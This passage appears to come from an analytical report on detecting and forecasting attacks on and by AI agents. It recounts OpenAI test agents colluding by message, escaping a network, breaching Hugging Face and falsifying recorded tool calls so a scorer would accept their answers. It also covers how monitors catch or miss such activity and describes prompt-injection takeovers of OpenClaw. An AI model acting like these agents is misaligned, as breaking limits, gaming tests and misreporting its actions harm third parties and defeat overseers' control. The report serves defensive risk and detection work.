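OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, roughly 14,000 a day, through a server that the agents needed only for installing software. About 700 joined the attack. The messages and files might have been lost among ordinary downloads in a count of all requests, but they would probably have stood out in a count of requests that wrote something to the server.

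The number of agents should also have made the operation easier to detect. More than 50 agents were exchanging messages within a few hours of the first one. A monitor that detects this behaviour in only 5% of participating agents would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) if its errors were independent. They may well not be, since a monitor that misclassifies one agent's messages may misclassify every agent's.

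The agents were open about their intentions in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. At least 20% showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions so that the test's automatic scorer would accept their answers, but they didn't seem interested in changing the record of their reasoning. That reasoning contained plenty of evidence for a monitor to find, though agents that expect someone to read their reasoning may write less of it down.

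Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false tool calls, in which the agent had run a different command from the one recorded. All the cases they saw were small. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the final logs its monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, comparing logs from different layers should reveal a substituted command.

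The independent report contains little about detection itself. Its scope excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned changes, so it does not check OpenAI's account of the 27 June decision. The data also omit a small part of the activity, and the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### Why the early signals did not stop the attack

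Missing telemetry caused some of the failure. OpenAI already had a monitor that read agents' reasoning, but it mainly covered internal coding work, not research runs like these. Many agents also shared one credential for the package server, which made their actions harder to attribute. However, OpenAI later dated many of the agents' actions to the minute, so much of the activity must have left records that no rule was checking at the time.

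There is stronger evidence that the company failed to interpret what it detected. One team saw the agents exchanging messages in May, and responders saw it again on 27 June. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the exchange or understand its significance. If the company had kept one open case for the package server, the responders who rebuilt the server on 5 July could have read about both earlier observations.

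They could also have asked which agents were likely to try again. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. These tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Blocking the agents' known routes didn't change their tasks, so they still had the same reason to look for another way out.

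It is less clear that anyone lacked the authority to stop the run. OpenAI has since given responders the option to end experiments and is defining who may pause what, which suggests that responsibilities were vague. But OpenAI doesn't describe anyone who wanted to stop the run on 27 June and couldn't.

If a day's pause would have cost $50,000 and a breach of another company $50 million, pausing would have been worthwhile at any probability of a breach above 0.1%. The responders already knew that agents were using the server as a route through the network, so the risk was probably well above that. But OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its hacking tests had produced before. If there had been hundreds, all harmless, the advice to continue would be easier to understand.

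### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has announced many changes to its monitoring. The right-hand column below shows when in the incident each might have helped.

| Change | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|
| A common monitoring baseline for identities, networks and cloud controls in all research environments | The new administrator accounts of 26 June |
| More sensors on host machines | Agents gaining full control of a machine on 9 July |
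| Decoy tripwires and automated tests of the controls | Agents searching for credentials and ways out |
| A reasoning monitor on training and evaluation runs | The first messages in May |
| A pause if staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert | The decision of 27 June |
| Tools to stop every run of one kind at once | The five and a half hours on 19 July |

The new 30-minute rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. On 27 June, the run continued unless somebody decided that it had to stop. The responders that day had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe.

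OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. Together, the two limits allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. On 19 July, a pause within that hour would have come more than an hour and a half before the agents began reading the stored secrets. Some of the tools are unfinished, including one that would end a run automatically if nobody answers the page.

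OpenAI claims the reasoning monitor it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This seems plausible, because hundreds of agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident whose outcome it already knew. It also says hindsight has helped it find this kind of behaviour in old transcripts. If it used the same examples to improve the monitor, the test would overestimate how well the monitor will do on something new.

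The claim also doesn't include a false-positive rate. OpenAI acknowledges that agents often look for shortcuts in training and that clever shortcuts are hard to distinguish from cheating, so false alarms could be common. Suppose a test launches 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly alerts staff to about 1% of them. Reviewing those 200 alerts at 30 minutes each would take 100 hours. Staff would have to pause many harmless runs or raise the alert threshold, and a higher threshold might have missed the July attack.

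An alert that pages staff also has to lead to action. OpenAI's monitoring tool alerted staff on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, so an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

OpenAI makes a similar claim about a second model that reviews risky tool calls in its coding product. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested. The result has the same weakness, since OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged.

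### Vendors' claims that existing rules cover the attack

The security vendor Elastic matched the stages of the attack to rules it already sells. For example, one group raises an alert when a data-processing program starts a command shell. Others detect programs that collect passwords, the use of stolen credentials and connections to unusual addresses. Elastic recommends keeping these rules on even for approved agents, because the rules detect what an attacker achieves, regardless of the tool used.

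This is sensible advice, but the matching doesn't show that the rules would have exposed the attack in time. Elastic worked from public descriptions and used mock data to replay the attack in a feature that groups related alerts. It says it isn't claiming complete coverage or reproducing Hugging Face's telemetry. It also doesn't say how many false alerts the rules would raise during a company's ordinary work.

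Hugging Face's experience suggests that this last figure matters most. Its monitoring produced signals during the attack, but it was hard to recognise in time that they were related. More rules would have produced more signals to sort through.

Elastic's list of signs that an attacker is an agent may be more useful to analysts. Hugging Face's responders saw commands repeated after they had already succeeded, expert steps followed by malformed ones, and searches that mentioned the benchmark. An analyst who noticed the benchmark's name could have guessed that the attack came from an evaluation. Elastic recommends using these signs only as context for other alerts.

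Mitiga's *Hugging Face Agentic Attack* describes a similar exercise, in which Mitiga modelled the attack against its own platform and scored its own performance. Neither exercise replaces a test on the buyer's own telemetry.

### How long other incidents went unnoticed

The table compares the stages of this incident with cases from earlier sections. Human contractors, not an AI agent, misused Anthropic's key, but their case shows how long unauthorised access to a model can last.

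| Incident | Time until someone noticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents create administrator accounts, 26 June | 9 days | OpenAI's responders, after the server failed |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet again, 8 July | 11.5 days until the next reported alert | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| OpenAI's agents extract data from Hugging Face, 11 July | Less than 2.4 days | Hugging Face, from correlated signals |
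| Contractors misuse a key for Anthropic's models, April | Several weeks after the route opened | An outsider, who tipped off Anthropic |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | Not until a later review of 141,006 test runs | Anthropic |
| A test agent at the UK's AI Security Institute sends data through Tor | Contained within an hour | The institute's own team |

The quickest response followed a signal of anonymity network use. Few test agents have a good reason to use such a network, so the institute's staff had few innocent explanations to rule out. OpenAI's agents were running hacking tools in a hacking test, which made their activity much harder to tell apart from permitted work. Six cases are too few to estimate a typical delay, and their delays don't all cover the same interval.

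### What case reports cannot show

The table leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed, which makes detection look faster than it is. Leaving missed attacks out of a company's own test results has the same effect, but the company can count the staged attacks it missed, while the number of real incidents missing from the table is unknown.

The OpenAI investigation turned up activity that might otherwise have stayed unknown. On 26 May, agents in a separate research run used six Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally made public. They created a repository on the site and set up a relay there to reach other websites. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. A company that has never had a serious incident may never search its old records this thoroughly, so it may report fewer problems than a company that has had one.

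Published accounts also depend on how much each company chooses to disclose. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures in late July, about a month before OpenAI released its full technical report. Details changed between accounts. An early timeline has OpenAI contacting Hugging Face on 16 July, while OpenAI's report gives the date as 17 July. Help Net Security reported that the agents took three partial datasets of benchmark solutions, but Hugging Face's timeline lists five datasets that they accessed.

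The agents' motive is uncertain. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face says it believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test, and that the agents had inferred the company might host the solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Responders who believed Hugging Face's explanation would have guarded the datasets containing the answers, and might have paid less attention to records of earlier test runs.

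Outside evidence covers only part of the attack. The vendor writing in SC Media found two public repositories where the agents had stored their tools and stolen files, and retrieved 510 of the 544 objects in them. The uploads span less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

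## Modelling the paths an attack could take

When OpenAI's responders rebuilt the package server in July, they blocked the routes they knew about, but the agents reached the internet again within two days. Threat modelling is an attempt to list possible attack routes before anyone uses them, so that a company can decide which to close and which to monitor.

### Ordinary threat modelling

A team usually starts by drawing a data flow diagram, which shows the people, programs and data stores in a system and what passes between them. The team then marks the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parts that the company trusts to different degrees. At each boundary, it lists what could go wrong and rates how likely and how harmful each problem would be. Microsoft advises teams to map the system as it really works, including how the software assembles the prompt and where a person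 must approve an action.

Part of the support company's list might look like this, with invented ratings from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| Boundary | What could go wrong | Likelihood | Harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket to agent | Planted text makes the agent open one stranger's record | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent to database | The agent runs a query that returns thousands of records | 2 | 3 | 6 |
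| Memory to later sessions | A planted note misleads the agent for weeks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Company network to database | A thief uses a stolen database token | 1 | 3 | 3 |

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the harm and works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The paper tries this method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, browse the web and send messages. In the scenario, a developer lets OpenClaw answer customers' emails, and a malicious customer sends hidden instructions that make the agent collect and send out other customers' records.

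They rated this risk 9, the highest score. Running the agent's commands in a container with no network access left the rating at 9, because the agent could still email the records or put them in the address of an image that the developer's chat program would load automatically. Adding a list of permitted email recipients and a filter for such image links lowered the rating to 3, even though the hidden instructions were still just as likely to take control of the agent.

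The same method covers accidents. An agent handling a routine request from the developer could leave the condition out of a database command and overwrite every booking. Giving the agent read-only access to the database prevents this.

If an attack works only when several steps all succeed, Van hamme and colleagues give it the likelihood rating of its least likely step. This is simple, but it ignores the number of steps. An attack with one step that works 30% of the time gets the same rating as an attack with three such steps, which works only about 3% of the time.

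### Turning the list into a forecast

The support company's table is static because its ratings change only when somebody edits them. It's also hard to prove wrong, since a theft next month would be consistent with a likelihood of 1, 2 or 3. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about the word "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage doesn't rise at all, people can see that the model was wrong.

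To make the table predictive, the company would estimate the probability that each event will occur within a stated period, such as three months. It would revise the probabilities when telemetry provides new evidence and later compare them with what happened.

### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows how one successful step makes another possible. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) uses a version in which each node is something the attacker has achieved, such as control of a machine. Arrows run from each node to the nodes it helps the attacker reach.

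A Bayesian attack graph gives each node a conditional probability, the chance that the attacker reaches it given what he has already achieved. If he needs every earlier node, the program multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If any one of them is enough, it calculates 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)… for the steps open to him. When an alert shows that the attacker has reached a node, the program sets that node's probability to 1 and recalculates the others.

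The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) notes that attack graphs almost always contain loops, for example when two machines can each be used to attack the other. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid loops by assuming that an attacker never loses access once he has it.

Large graphs also need an efficient calculation method. Listing every combination of outcomes for 40 nodes would take 8,192 GB of memory, but Muñoz-González and colleagues could handle graphs with hundreds of nodes by grouping related ones. They tested speed and memory use on artificial graphs, so the results don't show whether such graphs predict real attacks.

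Some of their assumptions fit AI agents poorly. They assume that success against one machine doesn't change the chance of success against another. But if a planted instruction works in one of the support agent's sessions, it will probably work in many others, because they all run the same model.

### A worked example

Suppose the support company wants to estimate the chance that someone steals thousands of customer records in the next three months. An attacker could do this through a ticket in three steps. The planted text makes the agent attempt a bulk query (probability 0.3), the database allows it (0.5) and the data leaves the company's network (0.4). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the whole path has a probability of

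0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06

A thief with a stolen database token could also take the records, with a probability of 0.05. If the two paths are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.06)(1 − 0.05) = 0.107

or about 10.7%. A control that stops 80% of attempts on the ticket path lowers that path's probability to 0.012 and the total to about 6.1%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the stolen token, so even a perfect control on tickets would leave a 5% risk.

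This assumes an attacker gets only one attempt. If he can file ten tickets with different wording and the control has an independent 20% chance of missing each one, at least one gets through 89% of the time. The company should therefore count repeated attempts from one account and limit them.

Multiplying the probabilities of a path's steps can give far too low an answer if the company estimated each one without assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, if one skilled group is behind most of the successes at every step, the path's true probability could be as high as 0.3.

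### When two paths share a step

Now suppose that stolen data has to leave through the same network exit on both paths. The token path's 0.05 is then a 0.125 chance that the thief gets the records from the database, multiplied by the same 0.4 chance that the exit lets them out. If the exit blocks the data, both paths fail, so they aren't independent. The correct total is

0.4 × [1 − (1 − 0.15)(1 − 0.125)] ≈ 0.103

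This is close to 10.7% because both paths are unlikely. If their probabilities are 6% and 5%, the total must be between 6% and 11%, however the paths are related.

The shared step affects the choice of controls much more. A control that stops 80% of thefts at the exit lowers the total to about 2.1%, compared with 6.1% for an equally effective control on tickets alone. The shared step also matters when the company learns something about the exit. If an engineer finds that the exit's bandwidth limit isn't working and data can leave freely, the total rises to about 26%.

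### When an alert fires

Suppose an analyst confirms an alert that planted text has made the agent attempt a bulk query. The first step's probability then rises from 0.3 to 1, and the total risk rises from 10.3% to 22.5%. That increase might justify suspending the agent's bulk queries before anyone knows whether the database allowed this one.

Muñoz-González and colleagues assume there are no false alarms, or that analysts have already removed them. The company can account for false alarms with Bayes' rule. Suppose this alert fires in 90% of three-month periods in which such an attempt occurs and in 10% of those without one. An unconfirmed alert then raises the probability of the first step to 79% and the total risk to about 19%. If the alert instead fires in half of the periods without an attempt, the total risk rises only to about 13%.

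The graph also helps after a theft. If customer records appear for sale and the company doesn't know how the thief got them, there is about a 59% chance that the ticket path succeeded and a 49% chance that the token path did. The two figures add up to more than 100% because both paths may have succeeded. An analyst might search the tickets first, but should also check how the token was used.

### Finding the probabilities

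For ordinary software flaws, researchers often derive probabilities from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how severe a flaw is. Muñoz-González and colleagues prefer the part of the score that covers how easy a flaw is to exploit, though this isn't a measured success rate either. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) extends this approach to attacks that pass through a language model and its tools. *ATAG* (2025) multiplies risk scores along each path through a system of agents and ranks the paths by the product. The ranking can help a team decide which path to examine first, but the product isn't the probability of an attack.

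The company can measure some steps of an attack path by staging attacks. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) starts with experts' estimates of how well a control works and then narrows them using observations. Each expert gives a middle estimate and a high one, and the model combines the answers while preserving the experts' disagreement.

Suppose the experts expect the ticket control to stop 80% of attacks, and the company gives their estimate the same weight as a test in which the control stopped 8 out of 10 attacks. The company then stages 40 attacks, and the control stops 24. The new estimate is (8 + 24)/(10 + 40), or 64%. If the two paths are independent, the estimated total risk with the control rises from 6.1% to 7.1%.

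Staged attacks show how often an attempt works, but not how many attackers will try. To estimate that number, the company needs evidence about what real attackers do.

### MITRE's OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of attacks on OpenClaw. It covered four cases dated between 25 January and 3 February.

| Case | What the researchers found or demonstrated |
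|---|---|
| Exposed control pages | Hundreds of OpenClaw control pages were open to the internet, with stored credentials for connected services |
| Poisoned skill | An add-on contained a hidden prompt that could run code on the user's machine |
| One-click takeover | A link on a malicious page could change the agent's settings and run commands outside its container |
| Remote control | Text on a web page could plant lasting instructions, through which an attacker could send new commands |

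MITRE broke each case into ATLAS techniques and drew the sequences as a single attack graph. Recurring techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection (giving the model malicious instructions in a message or in other text it reads), making the agent call a tool, and changing the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such techniques "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on".

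That is a strong claim to base on four cases, all of which came from security researchers rather than criminals. Researchers tend to look for new and striking attacks, while criminals may prefer to use a stolen password. Even if the cases were a random sample of real attacks, a technique that appeared in all four might be used in fewer than half of attacks, since a technique used in 47% of attacks would appear in all four cases about 5% of the time (0.47⁴).

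A technique can also be common without being a chokepoint, a step that every path needs, like the shared network exit in the worked example. In the case of the exposed control pages, the researcher could read credentials directly from a configuration file, so blocking prompt injection would not have protected them.

The investigation is still useful for choosing what to monitor. The one-click attack could switch off the setting that asks the user to confirm an action, so a company could raise an alert whenever that setting changes. MITRE listed the countermeasures against changes to an agent's configuration as "Still Under Investigation", which makes detection more important in the meantime. OpenClaw's developers and users also maintain their own model, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which combines ATLAS with data flow diagrams.

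### Maturity as a substitute for likelihood

MITRE has no figures for how often attackers use each technique, so its OpenClaw report uses the ATLAS maturity grades (feasible, demonstrated and realized) as a rough guide to likelihood. Only the highest grade, realized, means a real attacker has used the technique. MITRE graded most of the OpenClaw techniques as demonstrated and a few as realized, including sending data out through an agent's tools. Cunningham and Dotter report that users can now filter the ATLAS matrix by maturity.

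A company with few engineers could reasonably write rules for realized techniques first. But the grade only shows whether attackers have ever used a technique, so one used once gets the same grade as one used every day. A technique may also be graded demonstrated only because nobody has noticed attackers using it.

The grade also doesn't reflect the company's own system. Theft of model weights may be realized elsewhere, but it isn't a threat to a support company that rents its model. The company should therefore use maturity to help rank the paths in its attack graph, without converting the grades into probabilities.

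### What SaferAI asked its experts

Some researchers have tried to estimate the missing probabilities by asking experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted attacks, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Nine of the 20 authors did the work at the research organisation SaferAI. The team calculates the expected yearly damage from each kind of attack as

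attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing steps taken from ATT&CK, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The researchers decided against drawing an attack graph of one typical network because they wanted the results to apply to many different networks. The support company has a single system to protect, so a graph of that system suits it better.

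For each attack, the researchers first estimated the risk without useful help from AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task from Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. A Bayesian network links the test results to the factors, and a program samples from the experts' ranges thousands of times to get a distribution of total damage.

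The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These nine gave estimates for only one of the models, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor and task, an expert gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed the results and answered again. With ten factors and five tasks, this could require 50 sets of estimates per expert in each round, so the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts for the other eight attacks.

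The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI. On the ransomware model, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the language model's estimate.

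Differences this large arise easily when a model multiplies several factors. If one expert's value for each of the four factors is twice another's, the first expert's result is 16 times the second's.

According to the models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the risk for seven of the nine attacks. For espionage and for ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell, partly because the language model's uncertainty ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates. This removed some of the very high values and so lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think the results can help to set priorities.

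Other work finds similar problems with expert estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, apply Bayesian networks to phishing and also use expert opinion where data is scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that few people know both AI and a particular field of risk well, and that nobody has found a good way to check estimates against real outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the largest disagreements about severity concerned the chance of catastrophe. Cybercrime is easier to estimate than some of the other risks in the survey because there are past cases to draw on.

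### Whether rough numbers are good enough

The company guessed the numbers behind its total risk of 10.7%, but a manager who sees the decimal point may trust that figure more than the word "moderate", even though both rest on the same guesses. Van hamme and colleagues use coarse ratings for this reason. The usual reply is that a company only needs to know which risk to deal with first, and rough values can be enough for that.

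There is some evidence that experts can agree on which attacks are more likely to succeed even when they disagree on the probabilities. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compared two panels of human experts who had estimated how likely attackers were to succeed with AI models of different ability. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, but both panels thought success was more likely with more capable models. A panel of simulated experts gave higher estimates than either and put the cases in the same order. However, each model's ability was defined by the hardest task it could solve, so the order was fairly obvious. Agreement on whether a ticket or a stolen token is more dangerous would be stronger evidence.

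The support company can check its ranking by changing one input. The table shows the total risk with each of three controls, for the version of the example with a shared exit. Each control stops 80% of thefts at the point where it acts.

| Chance that the database allows a bulk query | No control | Control on tickets | Control on the token | Control at the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.1% | 5.4% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
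| 0.5 | 10.3% | 6.1% | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 13.4% | 6.7% | 10.4% | 2.7% |

The exit control is best in every row, and would remain best whatever probabilities the company used, because it reduces the risk on both paths by the same proportion. The company could choose it without agreeing on the probabilities if the controls cost the same and the exit control is as effective as the others.

The order of the other two controls depends on the company's guess at the chance of a bulk query succeeding. The token control is better if that chance is below about 0.42, and the ticket control if it is above. The company's estimate of 0.5 is too close to 0.42 to decide between them. An engineer could settle this by trying a bulk query with the agent's credentials, which would be more useful than asking more experts.

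The company can't decide how much to spend from a ranking alone, even a reliable one. Suppose a theft would cost $5 million and the exit control costs $100,000 for three months. The control lowers the risk by 8.2 percentage points, which is worth $410,000, so the company should buy it. If the true risks are all a tenth as large, the order of the controls stays almost the same, but the benefit falls to about $41,000 and the control isn't worth buying.

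The company would take a long time to discover such an error by waiting for thefts. If the risk really is 10.3% every three months, the company has about a 27% chance of going three years without a theft. It can test the estimates for individual steps much sooner, because attempted bulk queries are more common than successful thefts and engineers can stage as many as they need.

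## Forecasting attacks: the data and tools it would need

The support company guessed most of the probabilities in its attack graph. To replace those guesses with forecasts, it would need records of past attacks and a way to check each forecast afterwards. In ordinary computer security, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) already makes such forecasts every day.

### What EPSS predicts

EPSS scores the software flaws on the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw an identifier. Each score is the probability that sensors somewhere will record an attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. A private company generates the scores, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes them, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS Models*.

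The score counts an attempt against any target, even if it fails, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a given company has a 90% chance of an attack.

The most detailed public description is *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), which covers version 3. The researchers collected 1,477 inputs for each flaw, including the vendor, the type of flaw, its age, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone had published code that exploits it. The outcome data came from four organisations that run intrusion detectors and honeypots around the world. Over six and a half years, their sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 of the 192,035 flaws on the list.

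The model is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Jacobs and colleagues trained it on one year of data ending on 31 October 2022. They made forecasts from what was known on 1 December and compared them with the next 30 days of activity. Splitting the data at random could have let the model learn from events that happened after the date of a forecast.

### How well EPSS works

The usual alternative to EPSS is to fix the most severe flaws first, using CVSS scores. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares this approach with EPSS version 4, released in March 2025. A company that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have to fix 50.7% of all flaws, and would cover about three-quarters of those that attackers tried to exploit within the next 30 days. With EPSS, it could cover roughly the same share by fixing 6% of all flaws.

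Version 5 of EPSS replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026 and rates more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares the two on data from 4 May, using a measure of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Version 5 got 0.633 and version 4 got 0.514, where random guessing would get about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The measure doesn't show whether about 10% of the flaws given a 10% chance of exploitation are exploited. The company says version 5 is also better at this, but its announcement gives no figure.

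Version 3 scored 0.779 in 2022 on what appears to be the same measure. The flaws and the sources of outcome data have both changed since then, so the difference doesn't mean EPSS has become worse.

Those tests all come from people who build EPSS. Martinuz and Ceravolo tested version 4 independently in *Ties at the Top* (2026). They reconstructed each flaw's score as it stood 30 days after publication and selected the top 5%. They then checked how many of the flaws that CISA added to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in the following 180 days were in that selection. Of the 40 such flaws published between March and December 2025, the EPSS selection included 16 and the CVSS selection included 5. Of the 11 published in the first quarter of 2026, the EPSS selection included 3 and the CVSS selection included 4.

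The second result is weak evidence about either system, since a method that catches 3 of 11 could have a true recall anywhere from 6% to 61%. The test also had to leave out flaws already in the catalogue on day 30. This removed 92 flaws from the 2025 group and left 40, so the result doesn't cover the flaws that attackers exploited fastest.

### What the critics say

EPSS learns from what sensors detect. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) argues that this biases the scores towards flaws for which somebody has written a detection rule or set up a honeypot. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors mostly monitor network traffic at the edge of company systems and miss any attack without a matching rule.

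A second complaint is that EPSS scores flaws too low when attackers have already used them. Mell and Spring (2025), in the NIST paper *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, say this happens because EPSS ignores past exploitation, and they suggest replacing the score with 1.0 for any flaw on a KEV list. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to LEV* asks whether this confuses past exploitation with future exploitation. The objection seems fair, because attackers may have abandoned a flaw they used three years ago. Version 3 of EPSS also took some account of past exploitation, since one of its inputs was whether the flaw was in CISA's catalogue.

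Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST doesn't share the underlying data, the model or its code. Mell and Spring couldn't measure the accuracy of their own alternative because no suitable exploitation data was public.

*FORGE* (2026) criticises EPSS for giving weight to published exploit code without checking that the code works. The paper proposes having AI agents try the exploits, then adjusting the scores based on the results.

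### What exists for AI systems

Much of what EPSS needs has no equivalent yet for attacks on models and agents.

| EPSS ingredient | Equivalent for AI systems | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| A list of flaws with identifiers | ATLAS techniques | Partly: a technique is much broader than a flaw in one product |
| Daily outcomes from shared sensors | Confirmed attacks, pooled across companies | No public source |
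| Inputs that change before an attack | Published attack code, new model abilities, new tools | Yes, but scattered |
| Many flaws that nobody exploited | Comparable systems that nobody attacked | Rarely recorded |
| A prediction method | XGBoost or something simpler | Yes |
| A test on later data | The same | Possible once dated outcomes exist |

EPSS can already help with ordinary flaws in AI software, such as a bug in an inference server, if the flaw has a CVE identifier. But on 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 publicly known flaws that had no CVE record. An attack that plants instructions in a support ticket usually has no identifier either, because it exploits how agents read text rather than a bug in one product.

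The amount of data differs even more. EPSS makes over 300,000 yes-or-no forecasts at a time, and several thousand of the answers turn out to be yes. If the support company forecasts ten attack routes every month, it gets 120 answers a year, and perhaps five of them are yes. No choice of model can make up for this, so the company has to collect more outcomes or share them with others.

### The records a forecast needs

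An incident record should include the technique used and the dates when the attack began, when somebody noticed it and when others could have learned of it. Without the last date, a researcher testing a forecasting method on past attacks may accidentally give it information that wasn't yet available.

To calculate an incident rate, forecasters also need to know how many systems could have had an incident. Suppose 1,000 companies run support agents and 20 report a hijacking. A year later, 3,000 companies run them and 30 report one. Incidents have risen by 50%, but the rate per company has halved, from 2% to 1%. MITRE's OpenClaw investigation found hundreds of exposed control pages, but forecasters can't calculate a rate from that without knowing how many installations there were.

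The company should also record near misses, the attacks that a control stopped. If it records 40 blocked bulk queries in a month, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 29 to 54 a month. Estimating the rate of successful thefts that precisely might take decades.

Comparing attacks with harmless cases shows which conditions are associated with attacks. If 80% of hijacked agents could browse the web, that links browsing to hijacking only when fewer than 80% of all agents can browse. The researcher also has to follow every system to the end of the forecast period, including those with no recorded attacks. Empirical Security warns that, in its own commercial model, an absence of recorded activity means only that its sensors didn't observe any.

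### Where incident records come from now

MITRE runs AI Incident Sharing, a scheme in which organisations submit incidents and contributors receive anonymised accounts of them. Participation is voluntary, and participants probably have better security teams than most companies, so they may notice attacks that others miss. Outsiders can't see the data, so they can't calculate incident rates from it.

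Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, which favour incidents that are strange, harmful or connected to a famous company. Many of the incidents in these collections involve deepfakes or biased decisions rather than attacks on a system. A forecaster using the ATLAS case studies would have to separate real attacks from demonstrations.

Reports from AI developers contain much more technical detail. They can see activity across thousands of customers, which makes AI developers the closest equivalent to EPSS's sensors. But developers choose which cases to publish, and they mostly describe people misusing a model, since they may not see what happens inside a customer's database. Contracts that forbid them from keeping prompts also limit what they can count.

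Legal reporting duties could reduce this selection, though current laws cover only part of what a forecaster needs. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and has a similar duty for high-risk systems. Its definition of "serious" covers outcomes such as death, major damage and breaches of fundamental rights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but its category for stolen model weights covers only thefts that result in death or injury.

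The GDPR probably covers the support company's hijackings best, because a leaked customer record can be a personal data breach. The company generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. But it doesn't have to name the ATLAS technique in its notification, and a blocked attempt that exposed no data isn't a breach.

In ordinary security, a list of confirmed cases can leave out a lot. In December 2022, CISA's catalogue contained only 5.9% of the flaws that EPSS's sensors had recorded attackers trying to exploit. Some of that gap is deliberate, because CISA requires stronger evidence and its catalogue has a narrower purpose. But two careful organisations can also get very different counts of the same thing. The security company VulnCheck's similar list has 4,599 entries to CISA's 1,513, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*.

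### More detections or more attacks

Suppose attackers file 1,000 malicious tickets at the support company every year. The detector catches 20% of them in the first year and, after an upgrade, 50% in the second. The company's records then show attacks rising from 200 to 500, an increase of 150% that is entirely due to the better detector.

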